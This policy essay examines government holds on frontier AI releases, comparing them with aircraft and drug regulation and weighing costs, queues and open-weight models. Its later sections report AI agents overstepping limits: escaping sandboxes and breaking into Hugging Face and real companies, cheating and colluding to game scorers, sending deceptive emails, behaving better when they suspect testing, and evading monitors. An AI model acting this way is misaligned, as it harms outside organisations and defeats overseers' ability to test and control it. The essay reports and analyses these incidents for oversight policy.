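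The consequence of missing a review deadline probably matters as much as the time allowed. An FDA reviewer who needs another month can take it, because the agency has promised to meet only nine in ten of its targets and the drug stays off the market in the meantime. If an AI model is released automatically when time runs out, its testers must finish by then or leave something out.

### Aircraft and the maker's own tests

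An American manufacturer can't sell a new airliner for passenger service until the FAA certifies the design. The agency also approves the production system and issues a certificate for each aircraft. If the FAA later finds a danger, it can order repairs or ground the whole fleet. This combination of advance approval and emergency power helps explain why Dario Amodei used aviation as a model for AI rules.

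US regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and it entered service in 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. In both accidents, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

Boeing's own employees had done part of the certification. Congress had told the FAA to delegate some of this work, partly because the manufacturer has more engineers and knows its own aircraft best. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee concluded that Boeing had failed to classify the MCAS software as critical to safety. According to their report, which Good Morning America quoted, Boeing also played down how new the software was to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

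The MAX was also legally a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the review focused on what had changed. Limiting a review this way is sensible and saves time if everyone knows which changes matter. AI developers would want the same treatment for updated models, and OpenAI's plan would require a new evaluation only when a later version crossed a threshold. A developer that measured this itself might share some of Boeing's temptation to call a change minor.

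FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts who had found a problem, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Passing a concern up to managers can therefore get it dismissed as well as give it more weight. The managers had to work with Boeing on many other matters, and a technical objection could seem minor compared with the cost of delaying an airliner.

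Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, said the Boeing 737 MAX "was compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) notes that its Democratic staff produced the report. The head of the FAA denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

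The emergency power also failed at first. After the crash in Indonesia, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond if the nose dropped but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis from December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency believed it had time to wait for the software. The second crash came three months later. The FAA took another three days to ground the aircraft, after China and the European Union had already done so, and Trump announced the decision himself.

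The grounding had no expiry date and lasted 20 months. An emergency power works only if somebody is willing to use it before the evidence is complete. Officials may hesitate because grounding an aircraft is certain to cause expensive disruption, whereas they can let it fly and hope that nothing happens. A minister deciding whether to withdraw a popular AI model faces the same choice.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

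Regulators in these industries have more settled ways to judge products than testers of AI models do. The FAA expects a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers have agreed methods for estimating that. A drug company has to show in controlled trials that its product works. AI testers have no comparable standard for how likely a model must be to help with an attack before they call it unsafe. They can show that the invented model Heron breaks into a replica bank seven times in ten, but they can't estimate from that how many real break-ins would follow. The 737 MAX passed well-established tests and still crashed, so a certificate for an AI model, based on much newer tests, would deserve less trust.

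The lack of agreed tests also weakens appeals, because a judge reviewing a hold on an AI model would have little to go on except the opinions of the developer and the officials. In a merger case, the judge can compare the merger with decades of earlier cases.

AI models also change faster than these procedures allow for. An airliner may stay in production for decades, and a drug's active ingredient stays the same. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a ten-month review of the first would have ended long after its successor was ready. A developer may also change a model's filters during the review, or connect it to new tools afterwards. CFIUS can reject a notice if the deal changes materially during its review. If regulators applied that rule strictly to AI, a review might never end, or developers might delay useful repairs until it was over.

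The comparison with other industries fails most seriously on recall, though only for open-weight and stolen models, because nobody can find every copy. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX after two crashes because it could find every aircraft, and courts could at least consider breaking up a merged company. A model that runs on its developer's computers, as Fable 5 does, is easier to withdraw than an aircraft or a drug.

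## When is a delay worth its cost?

Holding back an AI model is worthwhile if the hold prevents more harm than it causes. For a hold of T days, that means:

q × L × r(T) > c × T

- q is the chance that the model will enable serious harm if its developer releases it on schedule.
- L is the size of the loss if that happens.
- r(T) is the share of the expected loss that people avert by using the T days.
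- c is the cost of each day of waiting, to the public as well as the developer.

Only harm that the model adds should count towards q. If attackers can do the same harm with a model they already have, q is close to zero and even a short hold is a waste. The suspension of Fable 5 wasn't worthwhile if Anthropic was right that eight other models could produce the same demonstration attack. Harm that a hold only postpones from September to October doesn't count either. To avert harm, somebody has to use the time to repair software, build better filters or prepare in some other way.

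### A worked example

Suppose there is a 5% chance that criminals will use Heron, the hypothetical model that broke into a replica bank, to cause $20 billion in losses, and that each day of waiting costs $10 million. The expected loss from misuse is $1 billion. In one version of the hold, banks get Heron at once and repair the flaws it finds. In the other, Heron stays in a secure government laboratory and nobody outside learns anything. All the numbers in the table are invented.

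| Length of hold | Cost | Harm averted if banks use the time | Harm averted if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $100 million | $150 million (15%) | $10 million (1%) |
| 30 days | $300 million | $450 million (45%) | $20 million (2%) |
| 60 days | $600 million | $650 million (65%) | $30 million (3%) |
| 90 days | $900 million | $750 million (75%) | $40 million (4%) |

A 30-day hold has a net benefit of $150 million if the banks use the time, but a net loss of $280 million if nobody does. Holds of every other length also do badly if nobody uses the time.

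A 60-day hold also satisfies the inequality when the banks are busy, but it is a worse choice than a 30-day hold because the second month averts $200 million more and costs $300 million more. Officials should therefore extend a hold only while the next day averts more than it costs, which is a stricter rule than the inequality.

The result depends heavily on q, the chance of harm. If q is 1% instead of 5%, a 30-day hold averts only $90 million in expected harm even if the banks work hard, far less than the hold costs. Testers can't yet estimate q to within a factor of five. The events of 2026 provide better evidence on r(T) and c than on q.

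### What did defenders repair?

The best evidence on r(T) comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview from April. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model. These organisations could do a lot in six weeks because they own their code and pay engineers to maintain it.

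Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, fared much worse. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up. The shortfall was partly due to timing, since developers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it.

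But the backlog remained in the autumn. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some without an outside review, and had patched 629 flaws, or about 12% of those reported. The totals cover flaws of every severity and include flaws found by other Claude models, so only part of this progress can be credited to restricted access to Mythos Preview.

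Anthropic has an interest in showing that its model is powerful and that restricting it worked. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's records about five months into the project and found 421 patches on the dashboard but only 202 in the detailed ledger. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and so competes for the same customers' attention, but the discrepancies are in Anthropic's own figures.

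The dashboard's patch count rose by 208 between Garrity's check and 2 November, or roughly 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the remaining reports, although some will turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing. The list of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000 over the same two months. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

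r(T) could have been higher or lower than the 12% patch rate. It could have been higher because engineers usually repair the worst flaws first, and a few of those can account for much of the danger. One patched flaw, in a security library called wolfSSL that runs on billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. But r(T) could also have been lower, since an attacker needs only one way in and a patch protects nobody until people install it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that many systems remain unpatched for months or years, and that the makers of industrial control systems may lack the money or the access to look for flaws at all.

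A 30-day hold probably prevents a good deal of harm to companies that fix their own code, but little to everyone who depends on volunteers or old equipment. Thirty days is enough time to check the report, complete one typical two-week repair, and install the patch.

#### Did defenders need the restricted model?

Defenders could have done some of this work without Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses that Anthropic had published to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. SC Media UK reported that researchers at the security company Semgrep found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 better than Claude Opus and GPT-5.5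 at spotting one common mistake, in which a website shows users other people's records.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. But an attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

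If both findings are right, the restriction let defenders search for many flaws with ordinary tools while attackers lacked an unusually good tool for exploiting them. That is a different benefit from the one Anthropic advertised. In that case, a hold can help even organisations that never get the restricted model, as long as they know it is coming and start fixing flaws.

### How long does the head start last?

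A delay helps defenders only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. SC Media UK reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. The first arrived in about three weeks. On 30 April Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected.

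A second closed model is a smaller problem than an open-weight one, which nobody can filter or withdraw. But open-weight models have been following fairly closely. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro was also much cheaper to use than two Claude models, though less capable. A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek and about $85 with either Claude model.

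Later tests support AISI's estimate. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, completed the simulated attack in only one of ten attempts. It did not take full control of its target in any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on three new and better-defended test networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group in June, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro about five months later, in November.

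Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Either the cut was too small to matter much, or general programming skill is enough to make a model good at hacking. Either way, a developer's assurance of this kind is weak evidence that its model is safe to publish.

This limits how long a hold on a closed model can be useful. A 30-day hold would end well before anyone could download an equivalent, but a six-month hold might not. Once an equivalent is available, each extra day of delay would cost c and avert almost nothing. Newer models also become more capable during a hold. Officials delayed GPT-5.6 for 13 days in the summer because of its hacking abilities. By 1 December, two later OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest test network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6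 Sol had failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Banks that spent the delay preparing for GPT-5.6 alone would have had to start again within months.

### What does a day of waiting cost?

When the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) told customers that its other models would keep working. Each day, users therefore lost Fable 5's advantage over the next best model, and they also had to switch without warning. The lost advantage was probably small for someone drafting emails and large for a firm that had just built a product on Fable 5.

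Spending data give a rough idea of how much a delay costs. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, in which Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models. A hypothetical developer with $30 billion in annual sales takes in about $82 million a day, so delaying a model with that share of sales would lose it about $9 million a day. The loss would be smaller if some customers switched to the developer's cheaper models. The public could lose more than the developer, because customers usually value a product above its price and some would have used the model to defend their own networks.

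OpenAI complained in June that government-controlled access kept tools from cyber defenders. It was right, but it also had a financial interest because it was losing sales. Officials could reduce the harm by giving defenders access during the hold, as they did with GPT-5.6.

#### Lost revenue

Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "material revenue losses", but it attributed these to events in February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and the Pentagon called it a supply-chain risk. For measures like the June suspension, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes only a warning of "significant reputational harm" and gives no sum. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely or large the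 harm is.

The suspension seems to have done little lasting damage. In July, the month after it, Anthropic's share of the business market in Ramp's data rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, a bigger gain than any competitor's. A longer or repeated suspension could do more damage, since customers who forgive one interruption may still refuse to depend on a supplier that has several.

#### Ground lost to foreign competitors

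Four days after the suspension, Gordon (2026) suggested in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the suspension could give a big boost to open models, including Chinese ones. This is a serious argument, because no American official can switch off a model that a customer has downloaded.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among hundreds of models, provides some early evidence. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week Fable 5 launched to 17.6% in the last week of June, while GLM-5.2's rose from zero to 6.7%. But GLM-5.2 was a new, cheap model that came out during the suspension, and it would have taken some traffic anyway. Total traffic was also growing, so Anthropic handled more tokens in the last week of June than in the week before Fable 5 launched.

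Token counts also overstate the loss. Another article in Fortune (2026) put Anthropic at about 12% of tokens on OpenRouter but roughly half of the spending there, because customers use cheap models for bulk work and expensive ones for hard problems. Ramp's lead economist wrote in August that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Ramp's customers are mostly American businesses, though, and the June order was aimed at foreigners. A bank in Frankfurt or Seoul had more reason than one in Ohio to wonder whether the US government would cut it off again. The evidence rules out a rush away from American models in the United States in the summer of 2026, but not a slower loss of trust abroad, which would result more from the unpredictability of holds than from their length.

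#### Small developers

A hold hurts a small company more than a large one, even if it lasts the same time. Suppose a start-up has one model, spends $1 million a day and has $45 million in the bank. A 30-day hold uses up two-thirds of its money before it earns anything. A large developer can keep selling its older models in the meantime. The public may lose little from a delay to the start-up's model because it has few customers, so a hold could easily pass the test and still bankrupt the company. The inequality also leaves out what customers lose later if they have fewer suppliers to choose from.

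The American framework doesn't currently put most small developers in this position, since it covers only closed models at the frontier. Part of their complaint is about being left out. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some open-weight developers aren't sure whether they could submit a model. Stan adds that the White House largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the meetings where it previewed the framework.

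A company outside the framework can launch whenever it likes while OpenAI waits a month, which Nolan notes could help smaller companies trying to catch up. All three holds in 2026 applied to Anthropic or OpenAI, so there is no direct evidence of how a hold affects a small developer. Exempting a small company that built a dangerous model would be a mistake, but the government could review its model first or let it sell to a few vetted customers during the review.

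### How many reviews can testers handle?

Under *Little's law*, a result from the mathematics of queues, the average number of open reviews equals the number of models that arrive per day multiplied by the number of days each review takes. This holds whatever order the models arrive in, as long as the queue isn't growing without limit.

Google released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). If each model had a 30-day review, the government would have an average of about 2.4 reviews open at any time for Google alone (4 ÷ 49 × 30). Five developers releasing models at that pace would keep about 12 open. This is three times the earlier estimate based on Anthropic's releases, mainly because that estimate didn't include a separate review for each small model or close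 variant.

Public accounts don't include the number of people who carry out the American reviews. Nolan reports that a mix of administration officials runs them instead of a single agency, which makes capacity harder to judge and probably harder to plan. If the government could manage five reviews at once, it would finish one every six days, while the five developers together would submit a model every two and a half days. The backlog would grow by about seven models a month.

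Queues become slow well before a review team reaches full capacity. In the simplest textbook model, with one team and random arrivals, a review that needs ten days of work takes 50 days in total when the team is busy 80% of the time, and 200 days when it is busy 95% of the time. Days spent in a queue are the worst kind of delay because they do as much harm as any others, but testers learn nothing from them and defenders may not yet know what to repair. If the law lets developers release a model once the review deadline passes, a long queue means that some models will be released without a completed review.

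Nolan thinks the framework may also restrict the developer's own staff while the government has the model. If it does, a slow review would do more harm, because engineers would lose a tool for their daily work, including work on the model's safeguards.

#### Thresholds and shorter second reviews

A government can reduce the load by reviewing fewer models or by spending less time on some of them. The table applies two such rules to Google's four releases, assuming for illustration that only one was a large advance.

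| Rule | Reviews open for Google | Reviews open for five such developers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days for every model | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| 30 days for the large advance, nothing for the rest | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 30 days for the large advance, five days for each of the rest | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Reviewing only models above a threshold saves the most work, but testers never see the models just below it. Short second reviews take a little more work and would catch some surprises, such as an update that makes a model much better at hacking without improving its general scores. They seem worth the extra work, provided that the testers decide what counts as a small change. Boeing's description of the 737 MAX software shows the risk of leaving that decision to the manufacturer.

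#### When should a case go to a higher authority?

Escalation also saves work, because senior officials see only the cases that testers can't settle. Escalation is worthwhile when the higher authority knows something the testers don't. An intelligence chief may know that a hostile group is already looking for tools like Heron, which changes q. A Treasury official may know that most banks run the same vulnerable program, which changes L. A minister usually knows less than the testers about the model itself.

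In Heron's case, waiting ten days for a minister's decision cost $100 million. If a wrong decision would cost $500 million, the referral is worthwhile only if there is more than a one in five chance that the minister will correct an error. Referral to a minister who almost always follows the testers' advice adds ten days of delay with little benefit.

A minister who often overrules them could be worse. Two presidents made opposite decisions on the same takeover of U.S. Steel within six months. In April, the White House objected to wider access to Mythos Preview partly because it wanted to keep enough computing power for the government's own use. That gave officials a reason, unrelated to q, L or r(T), to prolong the restriction.

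Still, somebody has to decide how much risk the public should bear for a better product, and elected officials have a stronger claim to make that choice than testers. According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A referral would be easier to question if the testers recorded their finding before sending it to a senior official, the official had about a week to answer, and an official who overruled the testers had to state which of their estimates was wrong.

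## Which dangers does a delay at release miss?

Delaying a model's release prevents only harm that would have begun with the release. It doesn't prevent damage a model does while its developer is still testing it, and it affects only models that the government has some control over. A delay also relies on tests, which may be less reliable now that the most capable models often suspect they are being tested.

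### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers with no open connection to the internet. It left off the filters that protect its public products so it could see the models' full ability.

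The agents got out through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. There they ran code on 41 parts of the production system and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through the software service, and within four hours they had a general method for working out the flags. They wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would reject flags obtained this way. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how to trick the scorer. Most of them ran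 on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

A hold on releases would not have prevented this. While officials examined GPT-5.6 during its hold from 26 June to 9 July, agents running on another OpenAI model of comparable size were attacking the company's own systems. Agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the software service on 26 June, and agents had reached the internet by 8 July.

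OpenAI had other chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw them exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to the hacking test, but they advised there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had such monitors in July but was not running them on these tests.

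#### The incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. It had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was connected by mistake.

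Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database of customer or business records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed anything.

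Nolan reports that a Meta model also broke into another company's systems, in an environment run by the same testing firm.

Developers run tests like these before a release, so a longer review could have meant more of them. Government testers had a similar problem when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs by Britain's AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had given the model internet access to match what an attacker would have. The model's behaviour in these tests included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails.

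AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If developers could release a model once a 30-day review period expired, a pause that long would let them release models without those tests.

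#### Can a hold make internal use riskier?

A hold could increase this kind of danger if the developer's staff keep using the model while they wait. Released models come with safeguards that internal versions may lack. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company.

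That comparison concerns a model's own misbehaviour. For criminal misuse, release is usually more dangerous because it gives many more people access. There is also no public evidence that a hold has caused an internal incident. The research prototype in the Hugging Face breach was not being held pending approval. But officials who order a hold should ask what the developer will do with the model during it. The American framework's reported limits on employees' access would help if they apply to the developer's staff.

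### Open-weight models

Delay before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are published. Anyone who downloads one can run it without safeguards, much as OpenAI ran its own models in July. OpenAI expects open-source models to match the abilities of those models soon. Yet the US framework doesn't cover open-weight models, even in the month before publication, when a review could still prevent harm.

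One good argument for leaving these models out concerns competition. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says the administration seems to fear domination by a few closed-model companies more than Chinese competition. A review adds cost and delay for the open developers who could challenge those companies. Chan also notes that many of the best open models are Chinese, so an American review could burden weaker competitors while missing the strongest ones.

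A better argument is that open models usually trail closed ones. In July, AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. By the time an open model reaches a given level, defenders may have had months to use a closed model of similar ability, and attackers may have found ways around the closed model's filters. The open model then adds less new danger, so delaying it does less good.

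But this argument supports reviewing fewer open models, not exempting all of them. An open model that is much better at hacking than anything people can already download would add a lot of danger, especially where organisations are slow to install security updates. A government could review only those models and have the developer offer them through its own servers for a month before publishing the weights. The developer would earn some money during the wait, and defenders could start looking for flaws in their software.

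### Foreign models

An American hold does not bind a Chinese developer, which also has little reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

The US government has considered other tools for Chinese models:

- an order allowing American companies to host them only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches;
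- trade restrictions, including the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence;
- an official warning against using them.

These measures could protect an American bank from a flaw in a Chinese model the bank uses. They would do much less to protect it from a criminal abroad who attacks it with the same model, since the criminal doesn't need an American host or licence. The European Union's power to restrict foreign models in its own market has the same limit.

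A hold on an American model may slow the development of foreign ones. Competitors who copy a model by training on its answers, a technique called *distillation*, can't easily do so before it is on sale. The benefit depends on how heavily they rely on distillation, and it lasts only as long as the hold.

A national hold can give defenders a head start of some months, but it can't stop the same ability from appearing elsewhere, as happened when Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable" approach to pacing frontier AI, which would address the problem more directly if China took part. Verifying it would be hard. OpenAI took almost a week to notice what its own agents had done to Hugging Face, and a foreign inspector would probably know far less about a company's computers than the company does.

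### What can a short test detect?

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will break a rule to finish a task. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

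The danger is a model that behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. The 96% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 behaved differently, because a model can correctly consider that it may be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. The figure would also be less worrying if the model suspected a test just as often in ordinary work.

There is some evidence that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start described the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this quick experiment very tentative, and it used only one task, which was an obvious trap.

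Robot experiments in *SayDo* (2026) gave a more mixed result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the other hazardous runs, but *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one run, the model suspected a test, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. Suspicion can evidently also make a model less safe if the model misjudges what the testers want.

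Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how large the influence was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

#### What this means for a decision

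Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs in ordinary use, and testers run the same task ten times. If the model behaves normally, they have a 98% chance of seeing it cheat at least once (1 − 0.66¹⁰). If it suspects a test and cheats only 7% of the time, the chance falls to 52%. The testers would need about 57 runs to get back to 98%. If the model never cheats when it suspects a test, no number of runs will reveal the problem.

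A bad result is therefore much more informative than a good one. If a model attacks a real person's account during a test, officials have a reason to hold the model even if it wrote that the person was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. But a clean result from a model that suspected it was being tested should do little to reassure an official deciding whether to end a hold.

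Models' awareness of tests is a smaller problem when the test measures ability. The invented model Heron could not have faked its seven break-ins at the replica bank, though a model could deliberately do badly to appear less capable than it is. The June order's benchmark measures hacking ability, so test awareness undermines it less than it undermines an alignment evaluation. But because the benchmark measures ability, it was not designed to find a model that would attack outsiders to cheat on a test.

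More time would help only if testers used it to run different tests. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in its four incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. Another two months of the same tests might have missed the problem too.

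*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes a different kind of test, in which researchers take contexts from a product's real use, have the new model produce the next response, and count how often it misbehaves. This removes most of the clues that the model is being tested, and in the study it generally outperformed traditional evaluations. The method is harder to use on agents that use many tools, and traditional tests are still needed for rare, severe dangers. A government would also need the developer's help, because the developer holds the records of real use.

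### Oversight that does not depend on a release date

Addressing each of these gaps would take some oversight before a model is ready for release or after it is released. The main proposals are to supervise internal use, monitor models continuously and require developers to report incidents.

#### Internal use

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI plans to help developers write best practice and does not want to impose requirements. The FRONTIER Act would go further by allowing emergency orders that cover internal use, but the Commerce Secretary would first have to learn of the danger.

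OpenAI wrote its new monitoring rules and can relax them, but they could be a model for a legal requirement. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that involves tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alarms, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, or if nobody reaches a decision, the activity must be paused. Pausing for a false alarm wastes some computing time, but this harms the company far less than mistakenly holding back a product would.

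Outsiders can check internal use if companies give them access. The evaluation group METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report in May. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. This shows that a government could get useful information from inspections before anyone proposes a release.

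#### Continuous monitoring

A monitor can watch a model for as long as it runs on the developer's computers, so it can catch behaviour that a 30-day review missed. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped from the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

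Reading a model's reasoning helps monitors detect misbehaviour, but it can also mislead them. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real, though Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in later tests. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Monitoring can't help with an open-weight model that somebody runs at home.

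#### Incident reporting

The August framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents involving unreleased models, people familiar with it told Axios. State laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face either. OpenAI published a detailed account, but Platformer notes that it was not required to. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate how the agents behaved, but their agreement mainly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. A government investigation could include the earlier warnings and the safeguards.

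Reporting rules also depend on someone noticing the incident. Anthropic found its cases only after it searched old records, and a deadline that starts on discovery gives a company little reason to look. A rule should require developers to keep records of their tests and search them for incidents.

A reporting requirement should also cover near misses. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach two days after detecting suspicious activity, so a faster deadline for reporting the breach would have achieved little. But before the breach, on 5 July, its staff had found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and the tests resumed two days later. A report on 5 July would have given officials almost a week to ask for a pause before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
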